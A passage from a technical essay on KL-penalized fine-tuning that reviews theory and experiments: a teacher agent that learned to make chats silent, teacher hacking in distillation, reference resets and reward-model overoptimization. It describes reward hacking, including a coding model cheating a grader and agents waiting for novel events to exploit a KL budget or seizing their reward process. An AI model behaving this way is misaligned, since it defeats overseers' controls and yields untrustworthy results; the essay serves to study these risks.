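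Next, the proof splices the search program into every model ν in the mixture. The spliced model ν′ behaves exactly like ν until E has happened, then runs the search program. The splice adds code for recognizing E, code for U and the stopping number, and some fixed machinery of length d, such as a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. If the total added length is Δ, the prior weight of ν′ is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.

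Before E happens, ν and ν′ make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. Summed over all the models, the spliced versions therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E occurs. From then on, they all predict the actions of π, so the mixture gives every sequence of future actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it. The log ratio between π and the mixture is therefore at most Δ·log 2, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

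The bound on KL(π||π̂) doesn't depend on the trusted policy τ, so it is the same whether the demonstrators were reckless or would never have acted like π. If they would never have acted like π, KL(π||τ) is infinite even though KL(π||π̂) stays below the bound.

The size of the bound depends on the programming language, which the theory does not specify. If the added code took 100 bytes, which would be very compact for a planner, the bound would be 555 nats. The theorem would then have no bearing on a budget of 10 nats. But an agent allowed to diverge by 0.05 nats per token can accumulate 555 nats in about 11,000 tokens, which it could easily produce on a long task.

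KL divergence from the reference adds up over time, so the agent uses none of its budget while it copies the reference exactly. If the task isn't urgent, it can wait for a simple unprecedented event and use the whole budget then.

### Why more data barely helps

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the bound, so although more demonstrations make the mixture a better imitator, they don't by themselves justify a larger KL budget. More data mainly reduces the number of simple events that are still unprecedented. Cohen's team suggest comparing the simplest event that was new to you last month with the simplest one that was new to you in your second month of life. The recent one takes longer to describe, which corresponds to a larger K(E) in the theorem.

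By Proposition 2 in the paper, K(E), the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come, grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm, the logarithm of the logarithm, and so on. The proof uses the event "the history has now reached length T", which is about as complex as the number T. Some enormous numbers, such as 10^(10^10), have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple number ahead. The exact growth rate comes from a 1970 theorem by Zvonkin and Levin.

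An agent may never run long enough to reach such a number. Powers of two give a more practical estimate, because the next one always arrives before the history has doubled in length. Describing step 2^n takes about log₂ n bits plus some overhead. After 10^12 steps, n is about 40, so log₂ n is about 5.3 bits. Squaring the number of steps to 10^24 adds one bit, so the designers could safely raise the KL budget by about 0.7 nats.

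K(v·P(h)) can grow with the data, although Cohen and colleagues write that only K(E) changes. P(h) shrinks exponentially as the history gets longer. Writing down a number of roughly that size takes a few leading digits and an exponent, and the exponent's length in bits grows with the logarithm of the history's length. For a history with a billion bits of unpredictable content, the total is roughly 40 bits, or 28 nats. For a billion billion bits, it is about 50 nats. This growth is much faster than in Proposition 2, but still far too slow for more data to be a practical remedy.

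*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), a later paper, gives a sense of how often such moments occur. It measures a moment's novelty by the probability that a randomly generated program, reading the history as it unfolds, would halt at exactly that moment. These probabilities sum to less than 1 over a whole history, so at most 1,023 moments can have a probability of 1/1,024 or more, however long the history is. Highly novel moments are rare by this measure, but a single one is enough for an optimizer that can wait for it.

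For Solomonoff induction, a clock reaching a round number is a novel situation, because the mixture contains models that change their behavior at step 2^40. One would not expect a neural network to give that possibility much weight. Cohen's team draw a more familiar parallel with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher who learned to say nothing

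To test whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained the chat teacher that learned to stay silent. They fine-tuned Mixtral, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time, to play the teacher. Unmodified Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

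An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5. The reward did not depend on the length of an exchange, so short exchanges had a high reward per token. If an empty exchange took 10 tokens and an ordinary one took 50, empty exchanges would yield 0.05 per token, while ordinary exchanges with a student who was delighted every time would yield only 0.02.

The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a value that worked. Once the agent discovered a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They switched to a hard KL budget for the whole episode and built it into the network. At each token, one output of the network sets the fraction of the remaining budget to use, which starts at about a sixteenth. The other outputs propose changes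 to the reference's token probabilities. The program mixes the proposed distribution with the reference's until their divergence matches the chosen amount, then deducts the log ratio for the chosen token from the budget. Training lasted 6 million steps, and the budget rose gradually from zero over the first 3 million.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used a large part of it early on to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. Continuing the pattern then used very little, much as later presses of "override" use almost none of the budget once the imitator assigns them high probability. The agent also used some of the budget to switch from double to single spacing between lines, which fitted more exchanges into the episode. With 10 nats, it did not have enough to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it still used nearly all of its budget to move toward silence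 and partly succeeded.

The researchers then asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons each side won, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against reference | 11.3% to 88.7% (±3.6) | 4.0% to 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10-nat agent against reference | 15.3% to 84.7% (±4.1) | 29.0% to 71.0% (±5.1) |
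| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% (±4.3) | 14.3% to 85.7% (±4.0) |

The intervals are as wide as one would expect from about 300 comparisons each, so they reflect differences between transcripts and not between training runs. There were only seven runs, three with 20 nats and four with 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs as insufficiently optimized because its agent earned much less reward than the others. This is a fair choice for studying what a strong optimizer does, but one of the four runs at that budget did not learn to earn a high reward. GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by current standards, and no people rated the transcripts, but a weak judge can still tell that a teacher who ignores the student is doing badly.

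The team also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The 10-nat agent fell silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent did so more often, even though a smaller allowance per token might be expected to keep the teacher closer to the reference. Switching to silence uses up divergence only once, and in a longer episode the agent can then stay silent for more tokens.

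An agent can switch to silence this way only if it may use most of its budget at once. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk by keeping a language model close to a safe one, also sets a budget for the whole text, but the allowance builds up at a steady rate per token, and any unused part carries over. If a 10-nat budget built up evenly over 200 tokens, the model could not use 8 nats at once until token 160. This would delay a switch to silence in a short chat, but in a long one, or with an agent that waits, enough allowance would eventually build up.

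### How closely language models resemble the ideal imitator

Cohen and colleagues prove their negative results for Solomonoff induction, an unrealistic algorithm that Mixtral does not implement, and they call this the main limitation of the results. They argue that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so if something goes wrong there, we should be wary of the same problem in machine learning systems as they become more careful and open-minded. This is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it leaves open how much of the theorem applies to any existing model.

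Several studies support the idea that neural networks are biased toward simple explanations. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn to classify the inputs of Boolean functions. They found a built-in bias toward functions of low Kolmogorov complexity that exactly offsets the much greater number of complex functions. Ebtekar and Cohen cite this work to defend using Solomonoff-style models as an idealization of large networks. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) found a similar bias in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. When both a simple and a more complex random process could explain the prompt, the transformer predicted as if the simple one had produced it.

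These results concern which explanation a network settles on when it has data. Cohen's argument relies on a slightly different claim, that the network leaves probability on simple behavior it has never seen, in situations it has never seen. The transformer study also measures simplicity by how many previous symbols a process depends on, not by program length.

Papers disagree about whether the comparison with Solomonoff induction holds for language models as a whole. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* argues that it does, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that it does not.

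There is also small-scale evidence that transformers depart from Bayesian inference on unfamiliar prompts. Ujváry et al. (2025), in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, found that transformers are slower than a Bayesian mixture to put all their weight on a single model. They can also generalize to new combinations of familiar parts where the Bayesian prediction isn't defined. In the alarm example, a reference that is slower to settle on a single model gives "override" more probability when the alarm sounds, so the first press incurs a smaller penalty. But it also gives "continue" more probability for longer afterward, so the later presses incur a larger one.

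The cloned robot policies that Rudner's team studied are a clearer exception, because they were overconfident far from their data. Such an imitator rules out far too much in novel situations, which is the opposite of what Cohen's argument assumes. Language models are less extreme, because they normally give every token some probability, but nothing guarantees that a given model errs on the permissive side. The theorem applies to imitators that are suitably uncertain where they have little data, and ordinary training doesn't reliably produce those.

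### What the silent teacher leaves untested

The experiment gives good evidence that an optimizer can make a behavior dominant even when the reference policy gives it only a small probability. The other steps of the argument are less well supported.

Cohen's team say that they have not verified the link between high reward and short descriptions. Silence is probably the best strategy for this reward, but it would be simple even if it weren't. In the theorem, the high-reward policy has a short description because it consists of an instruction to search for high reward. The search can take any amount of time, since Solomonoff's prior counts only the length of a program. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token and could not carry out such a search while predicting a demonstrator. So a real reference may assign plenty of probability to silence or repetition and almost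 none to a clever plan. This seems to me the weakest link between the theorem and current practice, though it gets stronger as models learn to predict people who plan well.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity. A further test could reward a simple behavior and a complicated one equally, and see which the agent can adopt while staying close to the reference policy. Without that test, silence may have been close to the reference policy for a reason other than simplicity. Web text probably includes worksheets and script templates with nothing written after a speaker's name. If Mixtral had learned from such pages, the probability it gave to silence would be partly an accurate copy of its data.

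The researchers also did not compare familiar openings with strange ones, so they did not test the role of novelty. In the theorem, the low-penalty switch becomes possible when something unprecedented happens, but the simulated chat began in an ordinary way. Their result is closer to the second half of the alarm example, in which a few unusual actions lead a predictor to assign higher probability to more of them.

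In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, a reader compared the result to adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In both cases, an optimizer maximizes a flawed function while staying close to normal data. Checking images at several resolutions makes classifiers harder to fool, so the reader proposed checking that a model's text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole text. A summary of the silent chats would certainly look odd, but the reader added that someone would need to test whether the odd summaries also have low probability.

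The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* asks why language models seem to find fewer bizarre solutions than the game-playing systems of the 2010s. One reply raises a similar concern about scale. It suggests that the KL penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could write fluent paragraphs that conclude in favor of cheating. This is an intuition and not a finding, but the arithmetic supports it. If the reference would decide to cheat once in a thousand times, deciding to cheat every time adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence, and the fluent text that follows from the decision adds none.

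### When high reward is harmful

The theorem shows that some policy close to the reference has nearly maximal proxy reward. If the reward is correct, this is good news, because the KL constraint leaves room for excellent performance. The result is alarming only if the highest-scoring policies are bad.

Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work for this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that when resources are limited, maximizing an objective that omits some of what people value can do unlimited damage to the omitted part. Turner and colleagues found in 2021 that optimal policies tend to seek power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals. The central case for Cohen and colleagues is an agent in the real world that could permanently secure maximum reward by taking control of the process that rewards it. They call it "fairly plausible" that only unsafe strategies of this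 kind could keep reward near its maximum forever. That may be true of an agent with a long life and a broad range of actions, but a model that answers one question at a time has far fewer ways to interfere with its reward, though it can still exploit mistakes in the scoring.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) measured such exploitation in a language model trained on coding tasks with a grader that it could fool. The measured rate of cheating was zero before training. After training without a penalty, the model cheated 49.8 percent of the time under the system prompt used in training. Increasing the weight of a reverse KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but the model's accuracy then stayed within 3 points of its starting value, so the penalty had also prevented most useful learning.

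This fits the trouble Cohen's team had with a fixed penalty, which either let the exploit through or stopped all progress. It also shows that a reference can hold back an exploit if the penalty is strong enough. That is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what becomes possible once the total divergence is large enough to allow a switch. Nobody seems to have repeated the silent-teacher experiment with a stronger model, or tested whether an agent waits for an unusual event before departing from its reference.

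The paper says that all leading language models are trained with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive reference. This is no longer accurate, as Lambert lists recent recipes that omit the penalty. Training without a reference avoids the risk that the reference is too permissive, but it also gives up whatever protection a reference would have provided.

Another objection from the LessWrong discussion is that imitation may extrapolate as well as reward does. If a developer can tell from past cases what deserves reward in a new situation, perhaps the imitator can also tell what normal behavior would be there. Another participant replied that reward extends further, because one can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to produce, or even predict, the steps that led to it. I find the reply convincing, but it also implies a drawback of any tight constraint. Some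 steps toward a cure would be ones no demonstrator would have taken, and a reference policy that excludes everything the demonstrators wouldn't do excludes those steps too. Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback in their own proposal, a more cautious imitator that asks for help when unsure. They expect it to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but offer no way to reach the best possible performance.

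## Distilled and repeatedly replaced reference policies

The reference policies discussed so far were mostly direct copies of the trusted policy. In practice, a reference policy can be several copies removed from the trusted one. A developer might train a large teacher on human demonstrations, distill it into a smaller student, fine-tune the student for reward, and use the result as the reference for the next round. Each step can add errors, but the penalty in the last round measures distance only from the most recent reference.

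### How errors add up along a chain

Let τ be the trusted policy, π̂₁ the teacher and π̂₂ the student. For any response,

log(π̂₂/τ) = log(π̂₂/π̂₁) + log(π̂₁/τ).

The student's reference error is the sum of the two copying errors, and each further copy in the chain adds another error to the sum. Like errors on different tokens, copying errors partly cancel when they are independent and add up when they are shared.

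In the three-action example, suppose the trusted policy uses the exploit once in a million responses, the teacher once in 10,000 and the student once in 100. Both copies are excellent by the cloning measure, since KL(τ||π̂₁) is 0.0001 nats and KL(π̂₁||π̂₂) is about 0.01. But each step makes the exploit 100 times more likely, and together they produce the 10,000-fold increase that let fine-tuning raise the exploit to half of all responses. A developer who compares the student only with its teacher will find an error of 4.6 nats on the exploit, but the error relative to the trusted policy is 9.2 nats.

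Repeated copying can also lose good behavior. Suppose each new copy uses the action frequencies in 100 samples from the policy it copies. An action that the trusted policy takes 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the first copy and a nearly 75 percent chance of being absent from the fifth. A lost action never returns, because each copy learns only from the one before. Language models rarely give a token zero probability, but random sampling can still make a rare behavior much rarer.

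### Teacher hacking

A developer can usually measure how far a student is from its teacher, but not how far it is from the people the teacher learned from. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, avoided this problem by using a language model, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL, as the trusted policy, or "oracle". For the main experiment, the oracle summarized 25,000 news articles, and the researchers fine-tuned an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student on the summaries. They then trained the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on 200,000 prompts for 50 epochs, or passes through the data.

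The researchers tracked a proxy distance, from the student to the teacher, and a true distance, from the student to the oracle, on held-out prompts. They define teacher hacking as training in which the proxy distance falls while the true distance rises. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the proxy distance on held-out prompts would also rise.

In teacher hacking, the student moves closer to the teacher but further from the oracle. If distance is measured by reverse KL, the earlier decomposition shows that the average of log(teacher/τ) over the student's responses must be rising, so the student is moving probability onto responses that the teacher makes too likely. The main experiments used forward KL, where a growing distance from the oracle means that the student gives less and less probability to the oracle's own responses. Reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric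 alternative, produced the same pattern.

Teacher hacking occurred when the student trained on a fixed set of teacher responses, one per prompt. The true distance fell at first and then rose, while the proxy distance kept falling. The first one to three epochs did no harm. When the teacher or the student generated new responses for every batch, both distances fell throughout. Experiments on translation and instruction following gave similar results.

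The students that trained on new responses were becoming more like the same flawed teacher, yet they kept getting closer to the oracle. So the teacher's flaws alone don't explain the harm. The harm seems to come from training repeatedly on a limited sample of the teacher's responses, and the experiments that varied the data support this.

| Data for distillation | Effect on the true distance |
|---|---|
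| Fixed set, one response to each prompt | Falls, then rises |
| Same number of responses, but half or a fifth as many prompts | Rises more |
| Two or three responses to each prompt | Improves |
| 90 percent fixed, 10 percent newly written by the student | Levels off instead of rising |
| At least 50 percent newly written by the student | No teacher hacking |

Prompt diversity made almost no difference in translation, possibly because those prompts were short and similar. Student size also mattered. When a 77-million-parameter student learned from the 800-million-parameter teacher, the proxy distance also rose slightly, which is ordinary overfitting.

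Tiapkin and colleagues propose a warning sign of teacher hacking that doesn't require an oracle. When they trained on new responses, the proxy distance (the distance to the teacher) followed a polynomial law, roughly c·k^(−a) after k training steps, which is a straight line on log-log axes. With fixed data, the curve left this line at about the time teacher hacking began. A developer could plot this distance during training and stop when the line bends.

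The plot is a useful sign of teacher hacking, but it may not show how bad the problem is, because cutting the number of prompts made teacher hacking worse while leaving the proxy distance almost unchanged. The experiments also used small models and did not include fine-tuning the students for reward. The results show that distillation can move a student away from the trusted policy, but they do not measure how much harm such a student would do as a reference.

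### What the teacher never knew

New responses help when the problem is a limited sample of the teacher's behavior, but not when the teacher lacks something that the trusted policy has. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, study this second case with three small neural networks that each turn a random input into a number. The true function t₀ depends on a hidden factor that the teacher t can't represent, and the student s learns only from the teacher. The imitation error is half the average of (t − s)², and the true error is half the average of (t₀ − s)².

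They prove that strengthening the missing factor leaves the student's training and its imitation error exactly unchanged, while the true error rises. The first part follows directly from the setup, because the teacher's outputs contain no trace of the factor. The two errors are related by

true error − imitation error = teacher's own error + E[(t₀ − t)(t − s)].

If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the last term is zero and the student has exactly the teacher's error. In the numerical results, the gap between the two errors reached about 0.27 for the most complex true function and hardly depended on the student's size. The gap grows roughly in proportion to the complexity of the true function.

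The bend in the proxy curve would not reveal the problem here, since nothing about the imitation changes. Hara and Hino contrast this with older models in which teachers make errors scattered randomly around the truth. These errors can average out, and a student with a well-chosen learning rate can surpass its teacher. Their own model measures squared errors in a single number rather than divergences between policies, but the point about missing information doesn't depend on that.

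*Iterative Calibration and Learning* (Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives a constructed example in which an additional penalty toward a pretrained model fails to offset the teacher's bias, no matter how strong the penalty is. The example has eight yes-or-no questions in two groups of four, and the student must give every question in a group the same log-odds of "yes". The teacher is as good as possible on six questions. On the other two it leans weakly toward "yes", although the answer to one of them is "no".

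The best possible student has log-odds of 0.5 for the first group and 0 for the second. A student that matches the teacher instead averages the teacher's log-odds within each group. With a penalty of weight β toward a reference that answers at random, its log-odds are 0.3125/(1 + β) and 0.28125/(1 + β). Changing β scales both numbers together, so no value of β gives 0.5 and 0. The teacher scores higher than every possible student, so its overall score does not reveal the problem. The loss in this example is small, at least about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, but it persists however long the student trains.

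*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a related result in which a step toward a higher-reward teacher lowers the student's reward. It also reports that in mathematics, a fixed teacher becomes less accurate at continuing a student's solution as the student's part gets longer. Sampling from the student avoids the problem of a fixed dataset, but it relies on the teacher's guidance in situations the teacher would rarely have reached.

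In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how often this guidance favors wrong answers. Student models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters wrote 16 solutions to each question. For each solution, the researchers computed log(student probability/teacher probability) at every token and added up the results. Distillation on the student's own responses trains the student to lower the average of this total, so it favors solutions with low totals.

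On mathematics problems, a wrong solution had a lower total than a correct solution to the same question in 21.7 to 39.0 percent of cases. On general knowledge questions, the range was 27.5 to 65.6 percent. A score unrelated to correctness would give 50 percent. The worst figure, 65.6 percent, came from the largest Qwen3 teacher, with 32 billion parameters, on a set of graduate-level questions where the 8-billion-parameter teacher gave 59.7 percent. On commonsense questions, the larger teacher did slightly better than the smaller one.

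Zhan and colleagues conclude that teachers often prefer wrong solutions. But a low total doesn't mean that the teacher assigns a solution high probability, because the total also depends on the student's probabilities and the solution's length. The figures still measure how often the distillation signal favors wrong solutions, which matters for training whatever the cause.

### An early test with damaged teachers

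A reward can supply information that the teacher lacks. Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, tested this on video games before most of the language-model work. He damaged trained teachers by adding random noise to their weights, then trained larger students in three ways. The first group only imitated the teacher during the teacher's play, the second only imitated it during their own play, and the third imitated it during their own play while also learning from the game's score. The table shows average scores as a fraction of the undamaged teacher's score.

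| Games | Damaged teacher | Imitation on teacher's play | Imitation on student's play | Imitation plus reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Atari games | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Four Procgen games | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Imitation alone produced students about as good as the damaged teachers, or slightly better. Adding the reward recovered part of the lost performance, although the uncertainty on the Atari games was large. This reward was the game score, which was the true objective, so the students could not gain by exploiting a faulty reward. The comparison included no student trained on the score alone, so it can't show whether a damaged teacher was better than none.

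### What a reference reset does

Some developers replace the reference during fine-tuning. A reference reset makes the current policy the new reference, after which training continues with the same penalty. Suppose the first reference is π̂, the reward r and the penalty weight β stay the same, and each round reaches its optimum before the reset. Then

π₁ ∝ π̂·exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁·exp(r/β) ∝ π̂·exp(2r/β)

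π_k ∝ π̂·exp(k·r/β).

The last line is also the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a penalty weight of β/k. In the junction example from the first section, five rounds at β = 1 and one run at β = 0.2 both raise the share of right turns from 1 percent to 60 percent.

The original copying error enters π_k once, through π̂, but an error in the reward enters k times, once per round. In the three-action example with β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to the ordinary answer by 148.

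| Rounds | Exploit, starting from the trusted policy | Exploit, starting from the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 49.6% |
| 2 | 0.75% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 32.7% | 99.98% |
| 4 | 96.6% | more than 99.99% |

A perfect reference delays the exploit by about two rounds but doesn't prevent it. The penalty also becomes a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. At the end of the second round, the run that began from the copy is only 0.63 nats from its current reference, but 4.5 nats from the original copy and 13.6 nats from the trusted policy.

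If developers train a new reward model for each round, the exponent becomes (r₁ + … + r_k)/β. The resulting policy is optimal for the average of the k rewards at a penalty weight of β/k. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the reward models but not errors they share.

Training seldom reaches the optimum exactly, so each round adds random errors. If a policy loses a skill by chance, a fixed reference keeps pulling it back toward the skill. But if that policy becomes the new reference, the reference lacks the skill too, and the penalty discourages relearning it.

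### Why resets can beat a weaker penalty

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets can do better than lowering β, although the equivalence suggests that they are only a slow way of doing so. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with a separate, larger reward model standing in for human judgment. The larger model labeled the data for the reward model used in training and also scored the final summaries, so the "true" reward could be measured exactly. A second set of experiments tested general instruction following, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge.

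The table gives the share of comparisons each model won against a reference response. The researchers tuned β separately for the runs with and without resets.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
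| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 20.6% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.3% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets gave large gains for three of the four summarization models, and the smallest Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed β matched the resets. The researchers also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty weight to β/i in round i, which gives every round the same optimum as resetting. This did better than a constant β but worse than the resets.

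Since the optima are the same, the difference must come from the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to how flat the reward is around the policy. In their account, a policy that exploits a reward model often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change in the policy loses much of the reward. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradients spiked. Once the reward stopped rising, the gradients and the sharpness fell, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. The next round therefore began in a region where the reward model was more reliable, and the new reference kept the policy near that region, which a lower β with the original reference wouldn't do.

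The measurements fit this account but don't prove it. The mathematical argument assumes Gaussian policies and a true reward that changes smoothly with the action, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. The paper also notes that a reward could have a peak that is flat and wrong. On the instruction task, directly penalizing large gradients without a reference policy beat both the KL penalty and the resets at every size, which is better support for the account.

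Resets had no consistent advantage on that task. Those runs lasted 500 or 1,000 steps, and the researchers kept the version with the best win rate during training, which may have cut off the long, flat phase that resets depend on. Longer rounds generally helped on the summarization task, so much of the benefit may require extra computation.

Ackermann and colleagues trace the technique to *ProRL*, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It reset the reference whenever the reward stopped improving, because the KL term had begun to overwhelm the reward. They list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among recent projects that dropped the KL penalty instead, and Kimi K2 among those that kept it.

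### When a newer reference is a better one

Whether a reset brings the reference closer to the trusted policy depends on the reward. Let π′ be the policy at the end of a round. Taking logarithms in the formula for the optimum gives

log(π′/τ) = log(π̂/τ) + r/β − log Z.

The new reference's error is the old reference's error plus the reward divided by β, up to a constant. If the copy made a response too likely, the error on that response therefore shrinks when the reward is low enough and grows when the reward is high.

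In the three-action example, one round at β = 1 with the faulty reward of 5 raises the error on the exploit from 9.2 nats to 13.1, and a reset would make the resulting policy the new reference. If human raters had instead caught the exploit and its reward were −5, its probability would fall from 1 percent to about 45 in a million, much closer to the trusted policy's one in a million. A reset would then make the reference safer, because the raters supplied information about the exploit that the copy had not learned from the demonstrations.

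New demonstrations can also supply such information, as can the teacher's own probabilities if the teacher is the trusted policy. A reward that only checks final answers gives little evidence of whether the demonstrators would have reached those answers the same way. The usual criteria for a reset give even less. *ProRL* resets when the reward stalls, and Ackermann and colleagues reset after a fixed number of steps, but a policy can meet either condition while exploiting the reward.

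Comparing the old and new references' loss on held-out demonstrations helps only partly. In the example with the faulty reward, the average loss rises from 0.62 to 1.42 nats, which should alarm a developer. But if the trusted policy itself were the reference, fine-tuning would still raise the loss from 0.61 to 0.73, even though almost all of the shifted probability would go to the good answer. A higher loss shows that the policy has moved away from the demonstrators, but someone still has to read its responses to tell whether the change is an improvement.

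The reference can also be updated without discarding the original. Song and Zheng describe a self-distillation method, SR-OPSD, whose target is a weighted average of the log probabilities of two models, a moving average of the student and a frozen model. A similar mixture could serve as the reference in reward training. With weight w on the latest policy and 1 − w on the original reference, the factor multiplying r/β grows from c to 1 + w·c in each round. It approaches 1/(1 − w) instead of growing without limit, so the effective penalty weight never falls below (1 − w)·β.

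With equal weights, any number of rounds has at most the effect of two ordinary rounds. In the three-action example, this would limit the exploit to 0.75 percent if the original reference were the trusted policy, but only to 98.7 percent if it were the copy.

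## When the reward model is wrong as well

Developers usually fine-tune with a flawed reward and a flawed reference at the same time. Write the proxy reward as r = u + e, where u is the reward the designers want and e is the reward model's error. The penalized optimum is then proportional to

τ·exp(u/β) · (π̂/τ) · exp(e/β).

The part before the first dot is what a trusted reference and a correct reward would produce. The other two factors are the reference error and the reward error, so the two errors multiply. In the three-action example at β = 1, the exploit's true reward is 0 and its proxy reward is 5. The table shows how often the optimal policy chooses the exploit.

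| Reference policy | Correct reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 0.00007% | 0.01% |
| Copy | 0.7% | 49.6% |

The exploit stays rare when only the reward model or only the reference policy is wrong. A developer who tests each one with an accurate version of the other would find little wrong with either.

### Where the reward model is accurate

A reward model learns from comparisons between particular responses, which come from a data policy, μ. The usual argument for the KL penalty, which *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) restates, assumes that μ is the reference. But the responses may come from older models, a mixture of models or human writers. In that case, staying near the reference doesn't keep the fine-tuned policy near the reward model's training data.

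*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* bounds the effect. For the same prompts, the average reward error under the fine-tuned policy π is at most

√(1 + χ²(π||μ)) × (root-mean-square reward error on responses from μ),

where χ²(π||μ) = Σ (π − μ)²/μ. The quantity 1 + χ² equals Σ π²/μ, which is the average of the ratio π/μ over responses drawn from π. The paper uses one symbol for the reference and the data policy, but the proof only needs the policy that wrote the training responses.

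Suppose the reward model in the three-action example overrates the exploit by 5 and is otherwise correct. If the copy wrote the compared responses, the root-mean-square error on them is 0.5, and fine-tuning against the copy multiplies it by up to 5. If the trusted policy wrote them, the error is 0.005, but the multiplier is 496. Both bounds on the average error are about 2.5, close to the true value of 2.48.

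The two cases differ in how easily someone could discover the problem. Ten thousand comparisons contain 20,000 responses. If the copy wrote them, about 200 would be exploits, so human raters could teach the reward model to score exploits low. If the trusted policy wrote them, there would almost certainly be none. Comparisons between human-written answers therefore don't test the reward model on the copy's mistakes. The copy's multiplier is already 10 before any fine-tuning, when the KL penalty is zero.

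The prompts in use can also differ from the labeled ones. If one kind of question makes up 1 percent of the labeled prompts and 25 percent of those in use, the multiplier grows by another factor of up to 2.6. A KL penalty compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't measure this difference. Developers can't compute the bound from preference labels, because the error it starts from depends on the unknown true reward.

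One response is to update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model after each round, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the current policy's responses. It then makes that policy the new reference, because the reward model is now most accurate on its responses. An ordinary reference reset keeps the old reward model. But reweighting only reuses existing labels, so it can't show that an exploit is bad if no one compared it with another response.

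### How true reward rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of overoptimization. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses from the initial policy, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

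They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d),

with different values of a and b for each method and reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. Under the first formula, the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and under the second at about 7.4 times. The team fitted the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, or 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats.

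Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was weaker. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion but peaked at nearly the same divergence.

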